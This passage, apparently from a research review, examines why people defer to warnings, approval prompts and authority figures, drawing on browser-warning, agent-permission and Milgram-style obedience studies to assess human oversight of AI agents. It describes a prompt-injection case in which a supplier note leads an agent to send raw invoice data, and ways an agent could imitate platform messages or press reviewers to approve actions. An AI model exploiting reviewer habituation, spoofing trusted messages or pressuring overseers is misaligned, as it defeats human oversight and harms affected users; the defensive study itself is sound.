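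Users did not come to understand the danger nearly as well. The researchers asked people whether ignoring the warning while checking email might let a hacker read the email or might give the computer malware. With Chrome's old warning text, 37.7% chose the right answer. With the new text, 49.2% did, which is no better than a coin toss. The researchers also asked what a hacker might see if someone ignored a warning on a bank's site. Only 18% of people who read the new text chose bank statements, while most chose an option that also included documents on their computer and photos posted by friends.

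This fits poorly with a strict reading of Wogalter's model, in which people have to understand a warning before they act on it. Many of the people who turned back probably saw which option the browser was promoting and chose it, which is a clear case of deference. A few may have missed the hidden link, though the researchers found no complaints from people who couldn't find it. A designer could use the same techniques to steer people towards continuing.

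The result also conflicts with Modic and Anderson's advice to make the wording concrete, since the new text named specific things an attacker might steal but hardly changed what people did. One reason may be that people decide too quickly to read much of the warning. Chrome users decided within 2.1 seconds on half of the certificate warnings they saw. People who answer a survey about a warning are likely to read it more carefully. Wording may matter more for an overseer with a minute to spare than for someone trying to open a web page.

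### Familiar sites and routine notifications

People may ignore even a well-designed warning if they already trust the site. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues (2014) examined nearly 3.9 million malware warnings in Chrome. Users clicked through 25.4% of warnings about sites they had visited before and 13.1% of warnings about sites they hadn't. In a survey of 1,397 people, participants said that a well-known site was unlikely to contain malware, so the warning was probably a mistake. They didn't seem to realise that attackers can break into reputable sites.

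Familiarity with a site did not always lead people to ignore a warning. In February 2013 an advertising company's systems were compromised, and malware warnings appeared on popular sites including YouTube and ABC News. The share of warnings that people clicked through fell from 15% to 8% that day. News outlets were advising people to heed the warnings, and social media posts confirmed that many others were seeing them. This outside confirmation may have persuaded people who would otherwise have trusted the site. When an overseer has worked with an agent for months without trouble, a warning about that agent likewise has to overcome a good record, and a second source might help it do so.

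Habituation, the weakening of attention after repeated exposure, is a different problem because it can affect people who have no opinion about the site. It can also spread from harmless messages to important ones. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) had 600 online workers sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs, with ten seconds for each. After each picture, workers had to click "continue" to dismiss a notification showing their score. For most participants, a single security warning replaced one of these notifications. It appeared either after the first picture, before they had seen any notifications, or after the fifteenth, when they had dismissed 14.

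One warning, about sharing the user's location, looked much like the notifications. About 25% of people clicked through it when it came first, and about 46% did after 14 notifications (odds ratio 2.6, 95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). Click-through on a similar-looking warning about a browser add-on rose from about 25% to 39%, though that increase could be due to chance. Click-through did not clearly rise for two warnings that looked different, but so few people clicked through one of them that the odds could have changed by anything from a sevenfold fall to a sevenfold rise.

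The researchers also checked whether people were just tired. Some participants saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning, and they dismissed it no faster after fifteen pictures than after one. Fatigue is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the workers may still have become more absorbed in the sorting or more practised at clicking.

The task took about five minutes, so notifications came much faster than most people encounter them. Chrome's redesigned certificate warning held up well in ordinary use. Users still heeded 61% of warnings several months after its release, though most of them saw no more than one a month. An overseer who dismisses dozens of an agent's routine notices every day is closer to the Batman sorters. If a serious warning shares the design of those notices, the overseer could be habituated to it before it first appears.

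### Disclaimers on AI answers

AI companies often attach a disclaimer to a chatbot's answers, saying that the answers may be inaccurate. This disclaimer has several of the weaknesses of a poor browser warning. It is vague, appears constantly, and is the same for right and wrong answers, so even someone who reads and believes it cannot tell which answers to check. As models make fewer mistakes, it also resembles a false alarm more often.

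Direct evidence is weaker than this reasoning. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people, mostly men and many with master's degrees, to rate short paragraphs of advice about finance, medicine and AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, while others had one in small text at the end, in bold at the end or in a banner at the top. Half of the 378 ratings were of paragraphs with persuasive cues of authority ("experts recommend"), urgency ("don't wait") or social proof ("millions of people").

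The cues did not increase trust, which averaged 3.90 out of 5 with them and 3.97 without. This is mild evidence against a large effect, at least for educated readers, who may recognise sales language. But the study combined the three kinds of cue, so a loss from urgency could have cancelled out a gain from authority.

Todkar's results on disclaimers are much less reliable. Participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them, and the averages for its three placements were between 3.23 and 3.40 out of 5. But the average was 3.12 even for paragraphs with no disclaimer, so the ratings are not a usable measure of a disclaimer's influence. Todkar also reports average trust by topic and by persuasive cue, but not with and without a disclaimer, which a test of disclaimers needs to compare.

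The "transparency trap" in the title is the idea that a disclaimer can raise trust by making an AI seem honest about its limits. The evidence for it is written comments, including one from a participant who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its weaknesses. The idea is plausible, but a few comments cannot show how common the reaction is or whether it changes what people do. The paragraphs in the AI category also carried a disclaimer about "general information about AI systems", so they are a poor substitute for a chatbot's answer to a user's own question.

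### What official form adds by itself

A browser warning interrupts people, names a danger and recommends a choice, so its success is weak evidence that looking official helps. The 2014 experiment by Felt and colleagues, which also tested a drawing of a criminal, comes closer to isolating the effect of an official look. In one version, the researchers added a drawing of a policeman to Chrome's certificate warning. Users clicked through 68.9% of these warnings, compared with 67.9% of those without a picture. When a designer restyled a copy of Firefox's warning with Google's corporate colours and buttons, the click-through rate barely changed, from 56.1% to 55.8%. Each version appeared more than 17,000 times, so the researchers would have seen an effect of even a few percentage points.

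Claims of expert backing have not worked much better. In *Personalized Security Messaging* (2017), Malkin, Mathur and colleagues asked 1,276 online workers to review websites, one of which displayed an imitation certificate warning. Some people saw an extra line such as "Security experts strongly recommend clicking 'Back to safety'", while others read that 81.3% of users had turned back or that doing so reduced the risk of fraud. Most of the lines had no reliable effect. A few seemed to work better for particular personalities, such as statistics for people who like to decide logically, but these effects did not appear in a follow-up experiment.

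All of these experiments added a badge or an endorsement to a warning that already seemed to come from the browser. The policeman may have made no difference because people already knew who was warning them. To measure the full effect of looking official, researchers would need to show the same words both in the browser's own format and in a different one, such as a message from a stranger.

Official wording does seem to help. The guide *Communicating Risks and Benefits* reports that the words "Government Warning" help people detect warnings on alcohol more quickly, which is an improvement at the first stage of Wogalter's model. Modic and Anderson's authority wording seems to have helped at the belief stage, but only among people who already trusted the browser's maker.

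Official-looking design therefore seems to work mainly by showing people who sent a message, and its effect depends largely on how much they trust that sender. Once a reviewer accepts that "Policy check passed" comes from the company's own platform, a shield icon probably adds very little. The layout of the buttons could matter far more. But if an agent can make its own message look like the platform's, it can benefit from the reviewer's trust in the platform without having earned it.

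## System messages and approval requests

To heed a browser warning, people have to give up what they were doing. With most system messages, which are notices that appear to come from the software or platform itself, people can carry on by agreeing, for example by accepting an update, confirming a login or allowing a change. The same is true of approval requests, in which an AI agent asks a person to permit an action before taking it. Haste and habit lead people to click past warnings, and also to accept system messages and approve requests. A user who clicks without reading therefore defers too little to warnings but may defer too much to approval requests.

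### Update messages during a memory test

Experiments can measure how often people accept fake system messages, which crime reports can't do reliably because people seldom report the messages they dismiss. In *Press accept to update now*, Williams, Morgan and Joinson (2017) asked 87 psychology students to memorise strings of nine letters and numbers. In nine of the 36 rounds, a message about a security update or similar fix appeared before the students could write the string down. It stayed until they pressed one key to accept it or another to decline it.

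Three of the messages appeared to come from a real software maker. Three imitated such a message but contained errors, including a misspelling, and three named no sender. Afterwards the students saw all nine again in an untimed questionnaire and said whether they would ordinarily accept them.

| Message | Accepted during the memory test | Accepted in the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine-looking sender | 66% | 72% |
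| Imitation with errors | 63% | 55% |
| No named sender | 56% | 27% |

During the memory test, students accepted more than half of the anonymous messages, and imitating a known sender raised acceptance by only 7 percentage points. In the questionnaire, it raised acceptance by 28 points, because students with time to think declined most of the anonymous messages. Pressure therefore made students likely to accept a message with or without an authority cue, rather than making the cue more persuasive.

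Every message claimed to be urgent and threatened some loss, so the experiment can't show how much urgency contributed. The students' explanations suggest it had some effect. About 61% of their reasons for accepting a message mentioned its urgency, the threatened loss or a trusted name, while 28% mentioned signs that it was genuine. One student wrote, "I don't know anything about computers so I just trust the little box."

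Students who considered themselves more aware of scam techniques accepted fewer imitations (a correlation of −0.36) when they answered the questionnaire at leisure, but there was no reliable link during the memory test.

Declining and accepting each took one key press, so students weren't saying yes to save effort. But they may have had little fear of damaging a laboratory's computer. Time pressure also may not explain the whole difference between the two columns, because the questionnaire always came second and asked what students would ordinarily do.

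### What an approval request shows and leaves out

Approval requests interrupt a person supervising an agent all day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, by default asked users for approval before it ran a command or modified a file. Answering a request often takes information that the request doesn't contain, even though each one looks like a small, self-contained question.

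*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in one supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into report.csv, which it then proposes to send to the auditor.

The screen shows the action, the file name and the recipient. The user can confirm that the agent is allowed to send files, that the auditor is an approved recipient and that the file name looks ordinary. The screen doesn't show the file's contents or the user's own instruction to send only totals. To catch the problem, the user would have to open the file, or find the copying step in the agent's log and connect it to the request. If the user approves, the auditor receives data that the user had said not to send.

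Approving a request can also permit more than the screen suggests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 user reports, points out that a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but authorises whatever code that script contains. A user who chooses "always allow" also approves future requests. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small study of people who use agents, 13 of 16 said they chose that option just to stop the prompts.

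Some requests never reach a person. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) estimate that about one in seventeen shared "skills" (instruction files that people write for agents to load) contains a line that loosens human oversight, such as one telling the agent to proceed without asking.

### How often people say yes

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of working faster.

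Records of what users do suggest even less scrutiny. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Plans come up less often than permission prompts and concern what the user wants built, which most users have opinions about. Rejecting a plan may only mean asking for a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people spot danger.

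In a more direct test run by Anthropic, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation could explain the drop, but so could tiredness or a wish to finish.

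Few programmers would run a clearly dangerous command on their own initiative, so nearly all of those approvals count as wrongful deference. The approval rate is probably higher than it would be in ordinary work, because the testers weren't working in their own codebases and had nothing to lose. Anthropic published the result while it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, a decision the result supports. Even so, a reviewer would need to be several times more careful than these testers to provide much protection.

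### Telling blind approval from justified trust

Since most requests are harmless, the 97% approval rate doesn't show by itself that users are careless. A better measure is how much more often people approve safe requests than harmful ones:

discrimination = P(approve, given a safe request) − P(approve, given a harmful request)

Someone who approves without reading scores 0, and a perfect reviewer scores 1. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands. If they approved safe commands as often as ordinary users approve prompts in general, they scored about 0.11, and about 0.02 after 50 prompts. These figures are rough because they combine two groups of people, but both are far below what a careful reviewer would score.

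Skipping a check can still be sensible for the person doing it. Reading a request is worth the time when

p × q × L > c

where p is the chance that the request is harmful, q is the chance that reading it reveals the harm, L is the time lost if the harm occurs and c is the time that reading takes. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, reading exposes half of those, and a bad approval costs four hours of repairs. Reading then saves an average of 7.2 seconds per request, so a user who needs 15 seconds to read one comes out behind. If the same mistake would cost a ten-person team a week of work, reading saves about 12 minutes per request.

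Many users seem to make a version of this calculation. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 98% were more willing to grant read-only access. Such trust is justified as long as the request shows the risk, which it doesn't in the invoice example. Reviewers will also read too little if they count only the time they would lose themselves, because a bad approval can harm other people, such as customers whose records are deleted.

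A reliable agent makes p smaller, which gives people a good reason to check less, but they may not notice when a particular task needs more checking. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who could program in Python each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a "silent" defect that the checks didn't catch. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

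Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). They did some checking of their own in 65 tasks, but in 23 of these the checking was generic, such as rerunning the example they had been given. In 35 tasks a participant's check produced evidence of the defect, but in five of those the participant failed to recognise it. One participant recalled running the tests and the supplied check, and "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". A passed check works as an authority cue here, much as "Policy check passed" might for a reviewer deciding whether to approve a deletion.

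Participants' confidence did not reliably indicate whether they had caught the defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 after 34 of the 43 tasks in which they missed it. The experiment had no group working without the agent, so it measured missed errors rather than deference, and some participants might have written the same bugs themselves.

Seeing the agent fail made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, too few to conclude that one success is enough to restore misplaced trust.

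Watching an agent can also make people notice less. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied people supervising an agent on websites with manipulative designs, such as boxes ticked in advance or hidden costs. Supervising helped people avoid the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they stopped the agent as soon as it did something unexpected. Yet they noticed fewer of the manipulative designs than people who worked alone, because they followed the agent's path down the page and ignored the rest. One said of the products the agent hadn't chosen, "I did not even see other ones." Stopping the agent when it does something odd is useful, but it doesn't protect people when a harmful action looks normal.

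In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the problem is partly that the same person who wants the task finished is also supposed to check how the agent does it. Approving a request moves the task forward immediately, while refusing one to keep the agent in check holds the task up. They add that people who hand work to agents lose the skill needed to judge it, so their oversight gets worse as they use agents more.

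Their position paper draws much of its evidence for the loss of skill from other kinds of automation and AI use. The coding experiment suggests that skill matters. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. The experiment doesn't show that using agents had reduced anyone's ability, and people who often delegated work to agents did no worse than those who rarely did.

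### Asking only about consequential actions

If people stop reading approval requests because there are too many, the obvious remedy is to send fewer and save them for actions that matter. Some evidence supports this. The supervisors that Tang and colleagues observed mostly accepted the agent's choices without much thought, but they almost always examined its actions when it explicitly asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order.

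Fewer approval requests don't guarantee that people will take more care, however. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action. Another group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

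The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the people who used them blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. People in this group approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. Having set rules, they may have assumed that anything still reaching them was probably acceptable. But the designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show that this was the reason.

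Someone or something also has to decide which actions are consequential. Claude Code's new default uses an automated check, which allows actions it judges safe and blocks those it judges risky. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. In Anthropic's test, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. It let 116 through, and the testers caught only six of those. People worn down by routine prompts would therefore have added almost no protection beyond the check. People who see only a few unusual requests might do much better, but the test didn't include such a group.

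Human reviewers did better in Yan's study. A third group in that study relied on an automated reviewer, which blocked about 15 percentage points more of the overreach than the people with rules did, but slightly less than the people who judged every action themselves. Those who judged every action had 18 plainly worded requests to consider, whereas some of Anthropic's testers had seen more than 50 prompts. Human review may work reasonably well when there are few requests, and an automated check is most useful when there are too many for anyone to keep reading. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

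### Showing the consequences of a whole workflow

Fewer approval requests wouldn't help the user with the invoices, because the request to send report.csv looks harmless no matter how carefully someone reads it. Hossain and colleagues designed a screen that shows the user's original instruction, the exact action and its combined effect. In this case, approving will send the auditor a file that contains raw invoice rows. Each claim on the screen links to the recorded events behind it. The reviewer still has to judge whether the action breaks the instruction.

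In the test, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests. The second-to-last column gives the discrimination score in percentage points.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Safe requests approved | Discrimination | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 37 | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 47 | 23 seconds |
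| Details, original instruction and full log | 33% | 88% | 55 | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24% | 86% | 62 | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the relevant facts. Organising those facts by consequence may have reduced harmful approvals further. The adjusted rate was 7.9 points lower than with the plain log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Organising the facts made no difference when the harm depended on a chain of several steps, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each screen.

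These volunteers knew they were there to judge requests, and half of those they saw were harmful. A reviewer who sees one harmful request a month might soon stop reading even a good screen. Reviewing a hundred requests a day would also take about 55 minutes with the most informative screen, compared with 27 minutes with the short descriptions, so that screen makes most sense for a small number of important actions.

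Reviewers may also defer to the summary, which would be automation bias again. For example, they may believe it if it wrongly states that a file contains only totals. Hossain and colleagues therefore built the summary from a separate record of what the agent did, never from the agent's own description. In a test on scripted cases, their monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations. They haven't yet tested whether people notice when a summary is wrong.

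The same monitor can block actions without asking anyone. In simulated attacks on two small language models, it cut runs that ended in an unauthorised action from 110 of 240 to 13, while legitimate tasks completed fell from 214 of 240 to 206. When software can settle the question that reliably, a person's attention is better spent on cases where the record is incomplete.

### A channel the assistant cannot write to

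A truthful summary is of little use if something else can alter or imitate it. Computer security has an old answer, the "trusted path". *Extending the Trusted Path in Client-Server Interaction* quotes an American security standard that defines it as a direct link between a person and the protected core of a system, one that "cannot be imitated by untrusted software".

*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) applies the idea to agents that work in a web browser. An ordinary confirmation may take its wording from the web page, so a malicious page can label a money transfer "Save draft" and trick the user into approving it. The card appears in the browser's own frame, where the page can't restyle it, add reassuring text or push details out of sight. It also shows where each detail came from, so the user can see when a recipient came from the page rather than from their own request. "Deny" is the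 most prominent button, and the response to Chrome's redesigned certificate warning suggests that this could matter a good deal.

The card keeps out content from the web page, but an overseer may also need protection from the agent. That requires the software to fill in the card from the action about to run, with the agent having no control over the wording. The platform should also accept approvals only through the card, so that the "approve" button on a convincing fake does nothing. This makes a fake much less dangerous, which matters because people can't be relied on to notice a message in the wrong place, given how few look at the browser's lock icon.

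Even then, the agent can use the ordinary conversation to explain why the next request is urgent, harmless, or important to it, and the user may decide what to click before the approval card appears.

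## Commands from a machine placed in charge

A company that asks people to check an agent's work may also put the agent in charge of a job. The agent can then give an order, such as "Approve the deletion now", without explaining why it is safe. Most of what psychologists know about orders comes from experiments on obedience. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* defines obedience as accepting a legitimate authority's demands even when they conflict with one's own values.

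### Milgram's shock experiments

Stanley Milgram ran 23 versions of his obedience experiment in 1961 and 1962, most of them at Yale University. He told participants that they were helping with research on punishment and learning. Each participant played a "teacher" who tested a "learner" on pairs of words. Whenever the learner made a mistake, the teacher had to press a switch that supposedly gave the learner an electric shock. The shocks increased with each mistake, from 15 volts to 450. The learner was an actor and received no shocks, but in the standard version the teacher could hear him scream from the next room.

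When a teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four scripted sentences, called prods. *Rethinking Milgram's obedience studies* (Jarrett, 2011) lists them in order: "Please continue", "The experiment requires that you continue", "It is absolutely essential that you continue" and "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the teacher still refused, the experiment ended.

In the standard version, 25 of 40 people continued to 450 volts. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, compared the different versions, including these:

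| Version | Continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, not crying out | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Learner in the next room, screaming (standard) | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Participant holds the learner's hand to a shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Participant reads the words while someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
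| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
| Experimenter leaves an apparent fellow participant in charge | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Two apparent fellow participants refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Two experimenters give opposite instructions | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Participant chooses the strength of the shocks | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

Obedience fell as the victim came closer and when the experimenter left. It was highest when someone else pressed the switch. An overseer who approves a harmful deletion is in a loosely similar position, because the agent carries out the deletion and the overseer may never meet the customers who lose their records.

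The last version in the table provides a baseline, since nobody told those participants to increase the shocks. Subtracting it from the standard version gives

D = 0.625 − 0.025 = 0.60

or 60 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44 to 76. Very few people wanted to give severe shocks, so the commands made most of the difference.

The numbers are less reliable than they look. Each version had only 20 or 40 participants, and *Meta-Milgram* notes that many of them seem to have doubted the set-up was real. Recordings also show that the experimenter often went beyond the four prods, so some people faced much more pressure than the script called for.

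### The order that nobody obeyed

In 2009 the psychologist Jerry Burger repeated part of Milgram's experiment. He stopped it at 150 volts, where the learner first called out in distress, because 79% of Milgram's participants who went past that point had continued to the end. Of Burger's participants, 70% were willing to go further, compared with 82.5% in the 1960s.

Burger, Girgis and Manning then studied what these participants said and how they responded to each prod. The prods worked less well as they became more forceful, and everyone who heard "You have no other choice" refused to continue. Jarrett reports that this led the researchers to question whether Milgram's experiments were about obeying orders at all.

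This finding is hard to interpret because only people who had already resisted three prods heard the fourth, and they might have refused however it was worded. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, add that the experimenter had promised participants they could leave at any time. The fourth prod broke that promise, which may have angered people more than its commanding tone did.

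*Nothing by mere authority* (Haslam, Reicher and Birney, 2014) dealt with the first problem by giving different prods to different people. Participants had to choose negative adjectives to describe groups that became more and more pleasant, which made the task increasingly objectionable. They kept going longer when the prod appealed to scientific goals than when it resembled an order. The researchers explain this as "engaged followership", in which people continue because they identify with a project and its leaders.

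Grzyb and Dolinski reject that explanation. They point out that the adjective task took place online, harmed nobody and put participants under no real pressure from an authority. They also cite an experiment in which people obeyed just as much when the "memory study" was supposedly a commercial marketing test. Evidence from supporters of engaged followership is mixed too. In *Engaged followership and toxic science* (2022), Birney, Reicher and colleagues found that people completed more trials of an unpleasant task for neuroscience than for social science in two studies, but not in a third.

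Loyalty to science is a doubtful explanation for Milgram's results. There is stronger evidence that blunt orders work badly on people who are already resisting, which fits the idea of reactance. A polite request can still have the force of an order, because people may hear it as one when it comes from someone in charge. A reluctant reviewer might therefore be more likely to comply with "The migration can't finish until you approve this deletion" than with "Approve the deletion now", although the first wording gives no more reason to think the deletion is safe.

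Another explanation is that people were afraid of confrontation. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis by Raphaël Künstler that grouped the versions of Milgram's experiment by whether participants had to openly defy the experimenter to stop. On average, about 55% of people completed the versions where stopping required open defiance, and 11% completed the others. If this explanation is right, commands in a text window should be weaker than commands from a person in the room, because people can click "reject" without confronting anyone in person.

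People may also be more likely to obey when they feel less responsible. Burger's participants were less likely to go past 150 volts if they said they felt responsible for what they were doing, and the experimenter told those who asked that the responsibility was his. An agent may not be able to give that assurance convincingly, but a company can give it for the agent by telling reviewers that they are not to blame for the system's decisions.

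### Robots in the experimenter's place

Researchers have tested obedience to machines mostly by putting a robot in the role of Milgram's experimenter. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) replaced the shocks with a tedious task. Participants spent up to 80 minutes changing file extensions from "jpg" to "png", in batches that grew from 10 to 5,000 files. They didn't know how many batches to expect.

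Half the participants had a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat as their experimenter, and the rest had Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice. Participants heard that the robot had advanced AI, but a hidden operator controlled it from the next room. Both experimenters used the same prods, none of which told participants that they had no choice. The World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014) lists the prods, which began with "Please continue. We need more data" and ended with "The experiment requires that you continue."

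*Aye, robot* (2014), an article on the University of Manitoba's news site, UM Today, reports that 46% of the people supervised by a robot kept renaming files for the full 80 minutes even after indicating that they wanted to quit, compared with 86% of those supervised by a human. Some people argued with the robot and then reluctantly went back to work.

The robot's size and voice seem unlikely to explain the gap. *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) compared several robot bodies and found no effect on obedience. In these experiments, 38% of people obeyed a disc-shaped robot resembling a vacuum cleaner, and 50% obeyed a machine resembling a computer server. Whether people thought a robot was autonomous or remotely controlled also made no clear difference. But the groups were small, with only 32 people in one round that tested three bodies, so the experiments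 could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Robots were even less effective at keeping people working on a harder visual task. In experiments published in 2019 and 2021, Haring and colleagues asked people to look for hostile targets in blurry radar images. When participants wanted to stop, a human or robot coach urged them to continue. Military cadets carried on for an average of 27.6 minutes with a human coach but only about 8 to 11 minutes with a robot. Civilians averaged 21.5 minutes with a human and less than 10 with a robot. Although the cadets were used to a chain of command, they were no more obedient to robots than civilians were.

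In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) found a smaller gap, with 63% of people obeying a humanoid robot and 75% obeying a human. People also worked more slowly and less effectively for the robot. People can quietly resist an order by following it without much effort, which a count of who stays until the end misses.

None of these tasks required people to hurt anyone, but *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) returned to electric shocks, with either a robot or a professor giving the instructions. The shocks were again fake, and the procedure stopped at the tenth switch, marked 150 volts, to limit participants' distress. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that 18 of 20 people in each group pressed every switch. The others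 refused late, at the seventh and ninth switches with the professor and both at the eighth with the robot.

The matching figures do not show that a robot has as much authority as a professor. With 20 people in each group, the true difference could be about 20 percentage points in either direction. The test also leaves little room for one experimenter to get more obedience than another. In Grzyb and Dolinski's 2025 experiment with a human experimenter, 36 of 40 people in the usual role pressed all ten switches, and at least half of them did so without being prodded. If nearly everyone obeys whoever is in charge, the experiment can show that people will follow a robot, but not whether they would resist it more than they would resist a person.

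All these participants had agreed to take part in research, but a field experiment tested a robot's authority over people who had not. On two Sunday afternoons, a large robot stood in front of an exit from a public building and told people to use another exit 30 metres away. When the robot used only its voice and a sign saying the exit was closed, 29 of 37 people (78%) complied. When it had no sign but also raised its body and spread its arms at people who kept approaching, 29 of 48 (60%) complied.

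The robot probably had a large effect, since most of these people had presumably been about to use the blocked exit. But it also stood in front of the button that opened the door, and some people may have preferred a short walk to squeezing past it. Others may have believed that the exit was closed, in which case they were accepting an answer more than obeying an order. The lower compliance with the aggressive version resembles the failure of Milgram's fourth prod, though the difference could be due to chance, and the missing sign may have contributed.

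### Commands from software

An AI agent that supervises computer work has no physical body. In an experiment published in 2019, Schneeberger and colleagues compared an animated character on a screen with a human instructor on a video call. Each asked participants to complete up to 18 increasingly stressful and embarrassing tasks, such as galloping like a horse and putting a condom on a banana. About 45% of participants completed all 18 tasks with either instructor, and participants reported similar levels of stress and shame with both.

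The largest comparison, *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026), did not even use a face. Its 977 American participants each saw 20 coins on a screen, worth ten cents apiece. One coin disappeared every second until the participant pressed "Stop" and kept the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign changed to a plus, which happened after 12 seconds. Pressing at once earned $2, while following the rule earned at most 80 cents. Breaking the rule carried no penalty and hurt nobody.

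Half the participants read that the rule came from ChatGPT, and the other half read that it came from another user of the website where they had signed up for the study. In the ChatGPT group, 64.3% of people followed the rule, compared with 63.9% in the other group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to 6 percentage points, which rules out a gap as large as the one in the file-renaming experiment.

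Whether people followed ChatGPT's rule depended more on what other people thought and did than on how they felt about ChatGPT. When participants had to decide in advance what they would do in different circumstances, 44% said they would follow the rule if hardly anyone disapproved of breaking it, and 74% if almost everyone disapproved. Attachment to ChatGPT did not explain their obedience. On an 11-point scale of closeness, they rated it 3.9 on average, compared with 5.7 for another user. Neither trust in AI nor a favourable attitude to it predicted who would follow the rule.

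This suggests that most people followed the rule because it was a rule, whoever had made it. Suri and colleagues note that similar experiments find much the same compliance when participants aren't told who set the rule, so ChatGPT's name may have added nothing. The human was a stranger with no authority, so the result shows that an AI can get as much compliance as a stranger, which is much less impressive than getting as much as a manager.

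*Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2023) reports four experiments with 1,701 people in total. Participants consistently followed unethical instructions less when they came from an AI supervisor than from a human one, including in an experiment with real incentives. The first experiment suggested that people resisted the AI partly because they saw it as having less of a mind. If so, resistance might weaken as AI systems come to seem more like people.

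Averages like these can hide large differences between individuals. *When Humans Obey AI* (2026) introduces a ten-item questionnaire, the Obedience to Artificial Intelligence Scale, based on six studies with 972 people. The scale measures how far people see AI as a legitimate authority and defer to its directions. In the last study, a chatbot running on the language model GPT-4o acted as the experimenter and told participants to cheat in a dice game. Participants who scored higher on the scale cheated more.

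That correlation has another possible explanation. High scorers also tended to be less agreeable and to have more "dark" personality traits, which include manipulativeness and callousness, so they may have been readier to cheat without any instruction. The paper distinguishes people who submit to an AI from people who exploit it. An order to cheat gives people in the second group an excuse to do what they already wanted, and their behaviour would still look like obedience.

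A machine may also influence moral choices without giving an order. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) studied 165 people who answered moral dilemmas alone, after hearing a group of people, or after hearing a supposed AI. The AI was a set of recordings scripted to give answers that most people would reject on the important questions. The researchers report more conformity when the recordings added a sentence or two of philosophical justification than when they gave only answers (*d* = 0.80).

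That would fit the finding that appeals to a purpose work better than orders. But the scoring is hard to interpret, because the paper counts answers as more conformist when they are closer to predictions derived from the people who answered alone, even though the AI's answers were supposed to contradict that group's. A clearer measure would compare how often people gave the AI's answer with how often people gave it when answering alone.

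### Why the results conflict

People obeyed a machine much less than a human in some experiments and equally in others:

| Task | Obeyed the machine | Obeyed the human | Cost of obeying |
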